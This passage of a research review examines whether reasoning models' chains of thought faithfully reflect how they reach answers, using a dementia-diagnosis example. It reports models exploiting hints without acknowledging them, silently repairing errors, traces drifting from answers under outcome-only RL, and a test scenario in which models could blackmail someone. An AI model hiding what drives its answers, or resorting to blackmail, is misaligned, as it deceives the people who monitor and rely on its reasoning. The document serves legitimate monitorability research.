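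Kimi-K2.5 shows a similar problem. Basu and Chakraborty say it needs written reasoning, because it scored only 3% on reviews when asked for the answer directly, and 0% with stricter formatting instructions. Those scores are also far below chance, so the model may have known the answer but not given it in a form the software accepted.

The paper documents one such error. An early version of the software misread Claude's answers on news topics and reported 27% accuracy and 73% necessity. After the error was corrected, accuracy was 86% and necessity was 3.5%.

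OpenAI doesn't show users o4-mini's full reasoning trace, so the experiment edited sentences from the visible reply. The model could then do more hidden reasoning before each new answer. Even if the figures were reliable, they would provide little evidence about the hidden trace.

### The medical exception

On five of the six tasks, 74% to 88% of o4-mini's steps were necessary. On MedQA, only 24% were, although o4-mini's accuracy was 100%. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that o4-mini writes concise medical reasoning with fewer separate steps, but each step in a short trace should usually matter more, because fewer other steps can replace it. The model may instead have already known the answers, or found several clues to each one. If unreadable replies inflated the other five results, they may also have affected the MedQA result least.

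The MedQA results for other models fit this last explanation.

| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 93% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 65% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 26% | 73% |

The models with high necessity did badly on the test. Basu and Chakraborty say that Gemini did reach wrong conclusions, but the same model scored 87% to 89% on MedQA in Afolabi and colleagues' experiments. The high necessity of Gemini and Nemotron is therefore poor evidence that they reason through medical cases step by step. The low necessity figures for Claude and DeepSeek are more trustworthy, because unreadable replies would have raised them.

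### A larger test on medical questions

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning traces of 14 models on four medical benchmarks, including MedQA. They cut traces short, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, swapped neighbouring steps or inserted a neutral sentence, then let the model continue. Averaged over these edits, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. It rose from 55% to 56% for the medical reasoning model HuatuoGPT-o1 and stayed at 60% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

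The average includes the neutral sentence, which should not lower accuracy, and accuracy can stay stable when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. But the models also did about as well without any written reasoning. Among nine open models, answering directly outperformed reasoning first by a median of 0.4 points.

Xu and colleagues call a trace decorative if it does not drive the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did drive the answer. They say their tests establish only that the traces are decorative. Even that is slightly too strong, because the question remained available to the model throughout. A model might normally follow its trace but work out the answer again from the question when the trace is damaged. The results do show that these models rarely needed an intact trace to answer multiple-choice medical questions.

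They also edited the questions. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B's trace still discussed the acute form, and its answer stayed the same. Across the open models, 73% of edits to severity, negation, age or sex did not change the answer and were not mentioned in the trace. Clinicians found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they checked, but a trace about the wrong form of the disease is a poor account of how the model handled the question.

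#### Cutting off a trace that already names the diagnosis

In 93% of cases, HuatuoGPT-o1 and the distilled R1 reached their original answer from at least one of three shortened traces (a quarter, half or three quarters of the original). This suggests that the models chose their answers early, although the shortened traces may already state the diagnosis.

In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) trained a clinical model with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and tested it on 434 descriptions of maternal and child health cases with a limit of 3,000 tokens. In 94 cases, the model gave no usable answer within the limit. Its unfinished trace explicitly named a diagnosis in 75 of these, and when the researchers made the model finish, it gave the same diagnosis in 67. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave no usable answer in 93 cases, named a diagnosis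 in 75 of them, and gave the same diagnosis in 58 when made to finish.

If the truncated trace still names the diagnosis, the model may be taking its answer from the trace rather than ignoring it. Researchers should therefore record whether the remaining text names the diagnosis, and report results separately for cuts made before the diagnosis first appears.

### Three findings that each suffice

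Low necessity can also mean that a trace contains several good reasons. Suppose the trace in the dementia case cites three findings: severe left temporal atrophy, a test showing that the patient has lost the meaning of many words, and a tendency to pronounce irregular words as they are spelled. The researchers hide the patient's record, so the model has to answer from the trace alone. Any one of the findings is enough for it to diagnose the semantic variant, so removing just one doesn't change the diagnosis.

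| Findings left in the trace | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| All three | Semantic variant |
| Any two | Semantic variant |
| Any one | Semantic variant |
| None | Alzheimer's disease |

No single deletion changes the answer, so necessity is 0. Each finding is sufficient on its own, so sufficiency is 1, and Basu and Chakraborty's score is 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. They would call this trace decorative, although the diagnosis depends entirely on it. If the record stayed visible, even deleting all three findings might not change the answer, because the model could reread them in the record.

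Basu and Chakraborty reject this objection, but their argument is flawed. They argue that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, removing a step disrupts at most one of them, so necessity can be at most 1/*k*. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on reviews would then imply at least 1,000 routes, which they treat as absurd. But when each route is enough by itself, disrupting one doesn't change the answer, so two routes can bring necessity down to zero. Their inequality also implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000.

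Their own experiment with artificial tasks suggests that redundancy affects how many reasoning steps are necessary. In three models that had few necessary steps in other tests, 3% to 18% of steps were necessary when a review contained one clear cue, and 28% to 35% when the cues conflicted. Tests might likewise show more dependence on the trace in a case with both temporal and hippocampal atrophy than in a textbook case.

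#### Testing steps in groups

As with facts in the question, the control is to remove several steps together. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing single steps was uninformative because models could recover the answer from the others, so the researchers kept a chosen group of steps and removed the rest. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a search for small groups of steps that preserve the answer. About 58% of steps were redundant on easy questions and 34% on hard ones. The redundant share also depended on how the text was split. It was 51% when each step was a sentence and 33% when each was a paragraph.

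*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a small demonstration on ten questions. After the researchers removed redundant steps, the average importance of the remaining steps rose from 0.41 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, deleting any two of the three findings in the dementia case would make the remaining one necessary.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, alter each reasoning step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once after changing the earlier steps too. They score the step by the average size of the two effects on the model's probability of giving its original answer.

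Suppose that when the other findings are intact, altering the sentence about temporal atrophy leaves the probability of the semantic variant at 95%. When the other findings are also altered, the probability is 90% with the original sentence and 10% without it. The effects are 0 and 0.8, so the score is their average, 0.4. The sentence counts as used, even though a deletion test would not have detected its effect.

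On competition mathematics, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's still scored at most 0.005. In another model, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Redundancy therefore doesn't explain every unnecessary step. But Zhao and colleagues alter steps by slightly changing their numbers, which would not work for a sentence about word meaning. A medical version of the test would need clinically meaningful changes.

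Even a good measure of whether a reasoning step is necessary may miss a step that helped. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that a strong model may reach the right answer to a logic problem when it restarts from any point in its trace. The paper instead measures how much a step changes the model's expected success.

### Repairs, unnatural edits and obedience

A model may correct an inserted error without stating the correction in its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into mathematical reasoning traces. On GSM8K, three distilled R1 models ended the trace with a wrong result but then gave the correct answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases.

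The answers alone might suggest that the models had ignored their traces, so Phan and colleagues hid the question to make the models work from the damaged trace. The silent repairs persisted, which is possible because the trace still contains the 3 and the 4. They also persisted on new, unpublished problems, so memorised answers can't fully explain them.

Silent repair seems much rarer when the model makes the error itself. When no errors were inserted, at most 1.9% of cases had a wrong trace followed by a correct answer. Most traces were correct, though, so a fairer measure is the share of wrong traces that the models repaired, which was 5% to 11% on GSM8K. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports no silent repairs except where the models had probably seen the questions in training.

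*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that models recovered more often when the error was large or when the correct value appeared earlier in the text. Silent corrections became less common under conditions that made open corrections more common. Researchers should therefore insert plausible mistakes and change or remove every other copy of the correct information.

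#### Replacements from the model itself

The model can also restate deleted content later in the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) remove a sentence, let the model continue, and repeat this whenever the same idea reappears. They then compare the answers from traces without the idea to those from traces with it.

This method also addresses the problem that an edited trace may differ from anything the model would write. In a test scenario where models could blackmail someone, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had an average effect close to zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. A handwritten edit may therefore have little effect only because it is unlike what the model would have written there.

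For the dementia case, researchers could regenerate the trace many times from just before the sentence about temporal atrophy and keep the versions that never mention it. This avoids unnatural text but introduces a selection problem. The model may already have been leaning towards Alzheimer's disease in the versions that omit the atrophy, so the omission may not have caused the different diagnosis.

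#### Following whatever the trace contains

The opposite error is to treat a model's response to altered text as evidence that it relied on its original reasoning. Hao and colleagues found that models often follow a strange instruction placed in their trace and treat it as their own decision. If inserting a false statement about the hippocampus changes the diagnosis, that shows the model can respond to its trace, but it may not have relied on the original statement.

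One control is to delete the original statement without replacing it. Another is to insert an equally confident but irrelevant statement, such as one saying that the cerebellum is healthy. If the irrelevant statement changes the diagnosis as often as the false one, the false statement's content probably didn't cause the change. Replacements sampled from the model are less useful as a control because the model may follow those too. This tendency also affects tests of medical image models, which need their own control for it.

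To examine a related risk, Basu and Chakraborty showed models their own reasoning with a wrong final answer attached and asked whether they agreed. Models with higher necessity-based scores tended to agree more often, but with only 11 models the correlation of 0.53 was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Basu and Chakraborty propose multiplying the necessity-based score by one minus the rate of agreement. The combined score correlated with models' ability to spot an inserted arithmetic error (0.66, p = 0.026), but this result also needs testing on more models.

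### Rewarding models for needing their steps

Prompting a model to depend more on its reasoning steps does not seem to work. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, necessity was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% under the usual prompt. They therefore propose a reinforcement learning method that drops a random step from the trace, rewards the model if its answer changes and penalises it if the answer stays the same.

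A second version adds a safety limit meant to stop training from pushing *V* below −0.05, where *V* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities with and without the step. This divergence can never be negative, so the limit can never take effect. The paper reports that training never triggered the limit and treats this as evidence of stability.

The measured value of *V* was 0.0000035, which means that removing a step had almost no effect on the model's answer probabilities. The method is supposed to make this effect large.

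The experiment was small, with 200 mathematics problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The new methods reached average rewards of −0.14 and −0.13, compared with −0.34 for ordinary GRPO. Because the reward includes necessity, it differs from a reward for correct answers, and a higher average does not establish better reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty did not measure necessity after training, and they acknowledge that a larger study should do so.

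The reward could also make explanations worse. A model that cites three independent signs of the semantic variant would lose reward, because its diagnosis stays the same when any one of them is removed. It could earn more by citing only one sign, or by spreading a single finding over several sentences that only make sense together. Doctors usually have more confidence in a diagnosis when separate findings support it, but this reward would discourage a model from reporting all of them.

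## How the two kinds of training change faithfulness

The effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on faithfulness vary. The effect of fine-tuning depends largely on what the example texts contain. Reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward tends to make hints somewhat easier to detect in the traces early in training, but the gain then levels off. In one set of experiments, it also made traces and answers disagree more often. Most of this evidence comes from small models and tasks outside medicine.

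Comparing finished models gives weak evidence about how training changes faithfulness, because the models also differ in size, data and design. Better experiments measure one model before and after training, or train several copies of it in different ways.

### Hints and outcome-only rewards

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), reports the best-known hint test of reasoning models. The acknowledgement rates mentioned earlier, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, come from this paper, and Young later reused its six types of hint. According to Young, the traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

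Chen and colleagues also measured how reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward changed the rate at which models acknowledged using hints. Young says the rate improved modestly and then plateaued. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young concludes that outcome-based training actively separates behaviour from stated reasoning. The 2% figure alone doesn't establish that, since the models may not have mentioned such hints before training either. But the experiment does show that a model can learn to rely on a hint without learning to say so.

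Diagnostic data could create the same situation. If most patients from the language clinic have the semantic variant, an outcome-only reward encourages the model to use the clinic's name to make the diagnosis, whether or not the trace mentions it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies rewards that don't match developers' goals as one cause of hard-to-monitor traces.

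Newer models have replaced the two that Chen and colleagues tested, and some of the 12 open-weight models in Young's test acknowledged hints far more often than those two did. But all 12 were trained with reinforcement learning, and Young lists fine-tuning in the training of only four, so the differences between them can't show what either stage contributed.

### One model at many points in training

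Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju followed two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, through 800 steps of GRPO in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). Fine-tuning had already taught both models to write long traces, so the experiment isolates the reinforcement learning stage. The reward depended only on accuracy and format.

At several points, the researchers tested the models on questions with hints, some of them from MedQA. A larger model, the monitor, read each trace and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the monitor's sensitivity (the share of influenced answers that it caught) multiplied by its specificity (the share of other answers that it cleared). A monitor that catches 60% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others gives a score of 0.54. The score measures what Xiong and colleagues call monitorability, which is close to acknowledgement, although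 a monitor may also notice an influence that the trace doesn't state.

The table shows average gains for the two models on science, code and general questions, including MedQA.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
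| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The middle column shows the best result from the first 300 steps, so some of it is due to chance. Even so, the early rise and later stall agree with what Chen and colleagues found. Training on science, probably the closest of these subjects to diagnosis, gave the smallest gain. In the larger model, it even slightly lowered monitorability on science questions.

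Monitorability did not reliably improve with accuracy. It depended more on the difficulty of the training problems. The smaller model's average monitorability was 0.39 when the researchers trained it on mathematics problems it could usually solve, but 0.21 when they trained it on problems it usually failed. They suggest that a model that rarely earns a reward does not develop consistent patterns of reasoning. If the same holds in medicine, training only on hard diagnoses would lose much of the benefit to monitorability.

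#### Did the models rely more on their traces?

Xiong and colleagues think not. More monitorable versions of the models produced less varied text and, when writing the answer, gave more attention to the question and less to the trace. "Attention" here means the weights a model gives to earlier tokens, which the researchers acknowledge are only a rough guide to what influences an answer.

Their more direct test, which swapped the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer followed, suggested the opposite for one of the models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the more monitorable versions also tended to follow the swapped conclusion more often. In the smaller model, the relationship varied on general questions. Following a swapped conclusion is weak evidence of faithfulness, though, because a model can copy the last line of a trace without using any of the findings above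 it.

### Why the rates are hard to compare across training

Training changes both how often a hint affects the answer and how often the trace reveals that effect. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can distort a comparison.

Suppose that a doctor's note suggests Alzheimer's disease. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs in which the model gives that diagnosis with the note, and *p*₀ the share without it. Some of the diagnoses with the note would have occurred anyway. At least a fraction

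*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

would not have. Let *T* be the share of all Alzheimer's diagnoses made with the note in which the monitor detects the note's influence. The quantity of interest is the monitor's detection rate among the diagnoses that the note caused. Nobody can observe it directly, because a single run can't show what the model would have answered without the note. But it must lie between

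(*T* + *R* − 1) / *R* and *T* / *R*

with the lower limit set to 0 if it is negative and the upper limit set to 1 if it exceeds 1. The upper limit assumes that as many detections as possible fall on diagnoses that the note caused, and the lower limit assumes the opposite.

In this invented example, training makes the model follow the note less often, while the monitor's detection rate stays the same.

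| | With note (*p*₁) | Without note (*p*₀) | *R* | *T* | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 0.80 | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| After training | 25% | 10% | 0.60 | 50% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

The upper limit, a common measure, rises by 21 points, but the lower limit falls by the same amount. Reporting only the upper limit would show a gain, even though the traces may be no more informative than before.

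Fu and colleagues found that, after one type of training, Qwen3.5-4B's score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points on logic questions with a suggested answer, while its score based on the lower limit fell by 6.22. Small changes in hint-test scores after training therefore need careful interpretation, especially if the model has also become better at resisting hints.

### Answers improve while traces drift

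Acknowledging a hint is only one part of an explanation. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, measured whether the reasoning traces of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, were consistent with their final answers. They call this consistency "faithfulness" but say it is weaker than causal faithfulness.

The researchers tested five open models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The questions tested simple visual skills, such as counting objects or telling which way something faces. In one condition, the researchers placed a false caption supporting a wrong answer before the question. In another, they wrote a false opening for the model's trace and let the model continue it. Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. Adding a phrase such as "but I could be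 wrong" to the caption recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Many of the answers that stayed correct after a false opening came with a trace that argued for a different answer. The models that best resisted the false text also had the most inconsistent traces, even on unaltered questions. Overriding the false text improves accuracy, but someone who reads the trace would expect the wrong answer.

Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO themselves, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Accuracy rose during training, but on ordinary questions the share of answers with a correct and consistent trace generally fell. A language model judged consistency, and it and two other judges all gave the same verdict in 89% to 94% of cases. Results varied between repeated runs, sometimes by more than they did when the training data changed, so the general direction is more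 reliable than the size of the decline.

The researchers tried two remedies. Including true and false captions and trace openings in the training data helped the model resist false captions, but consistency still gradually fell. Rewarding the model only when the answer was correct and the trace agreed with it preserved consistency. When they combined the two, the model tended to learn the shortcut of following the true captions and openings that happened to lead to full reward.

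This drift may not be inevitable, because four closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had much more consistent traces. The comparison is rough because the researchers could not insert the false text directly into those models' traces and had to prompt the models to begin with it.

### What reinforcement learning repairs

If fine-tuning teaches a model false reasoning, later reinforcement learning might correct it. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using school mathematics problems and a model with 1 billion parameters.

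The researchers first sorted a model's real mistakes into six types, such as arithmetic slips, invented numbers and forgotten steps. Software then inserted one type of mistake into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. Some versions had a false trace and a wrong answer, some had a false trace and the right answer, and others had a correct trace and a wrong answer. The researchers corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples, which gave 360 corrupted training sets, and also used one clean set. Every fine-tuned model then received the same GRPO training on correct problems.

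| Examples used for fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight three-line sums, all wrong | – | 69.3% |
| None | – | 35.0% |

(A problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is correct.)

GRPO almost completely removed the damage that corrupted fine-tuning data did to accuracy. After GRPO, even the model fine-tuned on the worst corrupted set scored only 1.8 points below the one fine-tuned on the clean set. Fine-tuning on eight false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, prepared the model for GRPO better than fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a solution and that reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works. The low score without any fine-tuning fits this conclusion,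 but formatting may partly explain it, because the grading software accepted answers in only one exact format.

Misra and colleagues measured whether the answers recovered but didn't check the traces. The most interesting case for faithfulness is training on false traces paired with right answers, which directly teaches a model to write one thing and answer another. After GRPO, a model trained this way could have learned to reason correctly, or it could still write false steps and ignore them, and accuracy alone can't show which happened.

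Developers may not need to filter every faulty step out of their fine-tuning data if the reward in later reinforcement learning checks answers strictly. Leaving faulty steps in is riskier for diagnosis than for calculation, where a false step usually makes the answer wrong and the reward therefore discourages it. A false statement about the hippocampus may leave the diagnosis unchanged, in which case the reward does not discourage the statement.

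### What fine-tuning does depends on the examples

Evidence on fine-tuning is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. In the audit by Jiang and colleagues, distillation raised both accuracy on medical questions and the share of false reasoning steps. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measures how much information each step adds about the answer. In medicine, fine-tuning lowered this from 0.39 to 0.22 per step, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly, to 0.42.

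The reasoning as a whole may still be as informative as before, despite the fall in information per step. The paper attributes the fall to redundant steps, and the total information would be unchanged if the fine-tuned traces had about 1.8 times as many steps. The model also may not have used an informative step to reach its answer. For example, a sentence that names the disease is highly informative about the answer even if the model had chosen that answer before writing the sentence.

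More favourably, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on reasoning traces increased what it calls "reasoning faithfulness" in a small Llama model. Models that failed to learn from scarce data or unreliable rewards had scored lower on this measure before reinforcement learning than those that succeeded.

Fine-tuning can also directly teach a model to disclose how cues influence it. Fu and colleagues gave a frozen copy of a model private instructions to describe how it used or rejected a cue, then trained the model to write such traces without the instructions. This generally made the influence of cues easier to detect, as did reinforcement learning with a reward for the same behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared training on rewritten traces with reinforcement learning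 under the same reward. Training on rewritten traces reached a monitoring score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. The aim of the training seems to matter more than whether it works by imitation or by reward, though the method affects how long training takes.

### When the reward favours using the trace

An outcome-only reward encourages a model to use its trace only if doing so makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose that in half of its attempts a model bases the answer on its trace, and in the other half it answers straight from the question. (Real models don't divide so neatly.)

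| Task | Success using the trace | Success answering directly | Average GRPO advantage of using the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculation | 90% | 20% | +0.70 |
| Familiar diagnosis | 80% | 79% | +0.01 |

For the calculation, the overall success rate is 55% and the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.50, so the advantage is (0.90 − 0.55) / 0.50 = 0.70. For the diagnosis, the advantage is (0.80 − 0.795) / 0.40, or about 0.01, so the pressure to use the trace is more than fifty times weaker. The format reward and the penalty for drift still keep the model writing fluent text, but neither makes the answer depend on that text.

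This would explain why the experiments disagree. Mathematics problems need intermediate results, so GRPO could correct unfaithful reasoning there. The visual questions in Zhao and colleagues' study mostly did not need them. Replacing the trace with an empty remark changed accuracy by less than 2.3 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and raised it by 5 to 6 points in the other two. Because accuracy depended so little on the trace, the reward would not have trained the model to keep the trace consistent with the answer.

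A question can be hard without requiring written steps. If the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, the easiest way to succeed is to take the hint without working anything out. This could explain why Xiong and colleagues found that models were less monitorable on harder test questions, which may seem to contradict the account above.

#### Which kind of task is diagnosis?

Exam-style diagnosis seems to rely more on recall than on calculation. Xu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower on medical questions when it reasoned first, while the scores of three stronger open models changed by no more than a point. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* concludes that hard medical questions depend more on knowledge than mathematics does. In the dementia task, a classifier that writes no reasoning performed nearly as well as the trained language model. Rewarding only the final answer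 therefore probably does little to make explanations faithful on such tasks.

Clinical work also includes problems that need several steps, such as calculating a risk score or reconciling a series of test results. The dementia case may fall between these problems and diagnoses that a model can recognise immediately. Severe left temporal atrophy on its own readily suggests the semantic variant, but a scan that also shows marked hippocampal atrophy gives a model more to consider. Which cases need written reasoning also depends on the model. As a model learns more medicine, it can recognise more diseases immediately, so the incentive to use the trace may weaken as its accuracy improves.

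### The missing test on a diagnostic model

No published study appears to have tested causal faithfulness in the same diagnostic model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) comes closest, but it covers only fine-tuning and uses models that are now old. Lobo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on question sets that included MedQA, using medical examples that contained answers but no reasoning. Before and after training, they applied three of the tests by Lanham and colleagues: truncation, paraphrase and filler.

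After training on MedQA, Llama more often kept its answer when its trace was cut short, which suggests that the answer depended less on the trace. The two GPT models changed little. A published example shows what may have happened to Llama. The question concerns a man with a painful eye and refers to a photograph that the model did not have access to. Before training, Llama's trace included a claim that the photograph showed a typical sign of herpes simplex and an argument for that diagnosis, but its answer was herpes zoster. After training, every step of the trace was almost the same sentence about a serious condition that needed immediate attention. Cutting such a trace short removes nothing useful, so the answer is likely to stay the same.

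This failure comes from training on answers alone, and it may not occur when the examples contain reasoning. Xu and colleagues provide a rough comparison with models trained on reasoning. The table shows how often, in three of their models, the trace did not reflect an edit to the question and the answer stayed the same.

| Model | Change ignored, by word matching | Change ignored, by a language model judge |
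|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 77.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 79.5% | 70.9% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 50.9% | 48.4% |

Whether HuatuoGPT-o1 did better or worse than Llama depends on the scoring method. The distilled model looks better by both methods, but mostly for a bad reason. By word matching, its answer changed without any mention of the new detail in 35.8% of cases, compared with 11.5% for Llama. It was more sensitive to the edits, and its traces rarely showed why. The models also differ in more than their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

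The step-removal tests by Basu and Chakraborty don't fill the gap either, because their groups of models did not isolate reinforcement learning.

The table lists the main comparisons. A dash means that the study did not isolate that effect.

| Study | Property measured | Effect of SFT | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Acknowledgement of hints | – | Modest rise, then a plateau |
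| Xiong and colleagues | Whether a monitor can detect a hint's influence | – | Early rise, then little change; depends on the data |
| Fu and colleagues | The same, with training aimed at it | Generally rose | Generally rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | Trace-answer consistency | – | Generally fell as accuracy rose |
| Jiang and colleagues | Step correctness | Fell in most tests | – |
| Misra and colleagues | Accuracy only | Fell with corrupted examples | Recovered |
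| Lobo and colleagues | Dependence of the answer on the trace | Fell in a small model trained on medical answers alone | – |

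## Training the answer to depend on the trace

Rewarding the correct diagnosis does little to make a model use its trace if it can answer just as well from the case alone. Some researchers therefore try to reduce how much the answer depends directly on the case, without grading the trace's content.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) changes the update step of GRPO to make the answer depend on the trace. The model generates outputs and receives rewards as usual, but the update restricts what the model can learn from the question itself.

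### Measuring where the answer comes from

Let *P* be the prompt (the case and the question), *C* the trace and *A* the answer. Jia and colleagues set three requirements for the trace as a whole:

- Sufficiency: the trace alone determines the answer. The entropy *H*(*A* | *C*), which is the uncertainty about the answer given the trace, is low.
- Completeness: given the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer. The conditional mutual information *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
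- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The language-clinic explanation meets the first requirement because severe left temporal atrophy is enough to suggest the semantic variant. It fails the second because changing the clinic's name would affect the answer even if the trace stayed the same.

To measure sufficiency, the researchers give the trace to a separate reference model and calculate the entropy of its answers, −Σ *q*(*y*) log *q*(*y*), where *q*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*. If the reference model gives the semantic variant 95% and Alzheimer's disease 5%, the entropy is 0.20 (with natural logarithms). If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69. Low entropy shows only that the reference model strongly favors one answer after reading the trace, and that answer may not be the one the original model gave.

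For the other two requirements, the researchers tried two kinds of measure. One blocks the answer's attention to part of the text and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the answer probabilities move:

direct effect = *D*( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *C*) )

necessity = *D*( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*) )

The other kind uses gradients. For each token *t*, *g*ₜ is the size of the gradient of the answer's loss, or how strongly the loss responds to a tiny change in that token's input. Then

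direct effect = (sum of *g*ₜ over the prompt) / (sum of *g*ₜ over all tokens)

necessity = (sum of *g*ₜ over the trace) / (sum of *g*ₜ over all tokens)

If the sums are 30 for the prompt, 60 for the trace and 10 for the answer's own tokens, the direct effect is 0.3 and the necessity is 0.6. A faithful trace should have a low direct effect and a high necessity.

#### Why they prefer gradients

Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen's traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy measure and both gradient measures, but as less faithful on the divergence measure of necessity. This may be because Qwen could also answer from the prompt, which would make the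 trace less necessary.

The divergence measure of direct effect becomes unstable when the model is nearly certain of its answer, as models often are after reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives the semantic variant a probability of nearly 100%. If hiding the case cuts that probability to 1%, the divergence is about 4.6. If the probability falls to 0.1%, the divergence is about 6.9, which is 50% larger even though the diagnosis changes completely in both cases. In one of the trained models, this measure varied erratically with the model's certainty, while the gradient measure varied more smoothly.

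These are good reasons to distrust the divergence measures, but the evidence for the gradient measures is thin. With only two models to rank, a useless measure would get the order right half the time by chance. The gradient measures also sum over tokens, so a longer trace tends to get a larger share. The gradient for a prompt token includes influence that passes through the model's internal states at the trace's tokens, so it does not capture only the prompt's direct effect. Jia and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests.

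### Four changes to the update

An ordinary GRPO update recalculates the probability of each token in an output (the forward pass), then works backwards to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). Each of the four methods changes this calculation.

- **Update Mask** blocks the answer's attention to the prompt during the forward pass. It sets the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the answer has to draw on the trace. The drawback is that the model wrote the output with the prompt visible, so the update applies to a slightly different computation.
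- **Gradient Mask** avoids that mismatch. The forward pass is normal, but the backward pass ignores the attention links from the answer to the prompt, so training doesn't directly strengthen them.
- **CoT Gradient** ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for the trace) also keeps the forward pass normal. A layer of the network computes *Y* = *XW* + *b*, where *X* represents the tokens and *W* is a table of weights. The method treats *W* as fixed at prompt and answer tokens, so the weights change only through their effect at the trace's tokens.
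- **FACT** (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) makes the prompt less reliable. It finds the small change to the model's representation of the prompt that would most increase the loss, ε × sign(gradient), adds that change, and then calculates the update. The model learns to give the same answer despite the disturbance.

All four methods apply only during training updates. When a doctor uses the trained model, the answer can still draw on the whole case, so these methods discourage the model from bypassing the trace but do not prevent it.

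### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

The main experiment trained Gemma3-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on multiplication and division problems. Each problem included a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, which was correct 75% of the time during training. Because the reward depended only on the answer, a model could score about 75% by copying the guess, much as a diagnostic model could do well by relying on the clinic's name.

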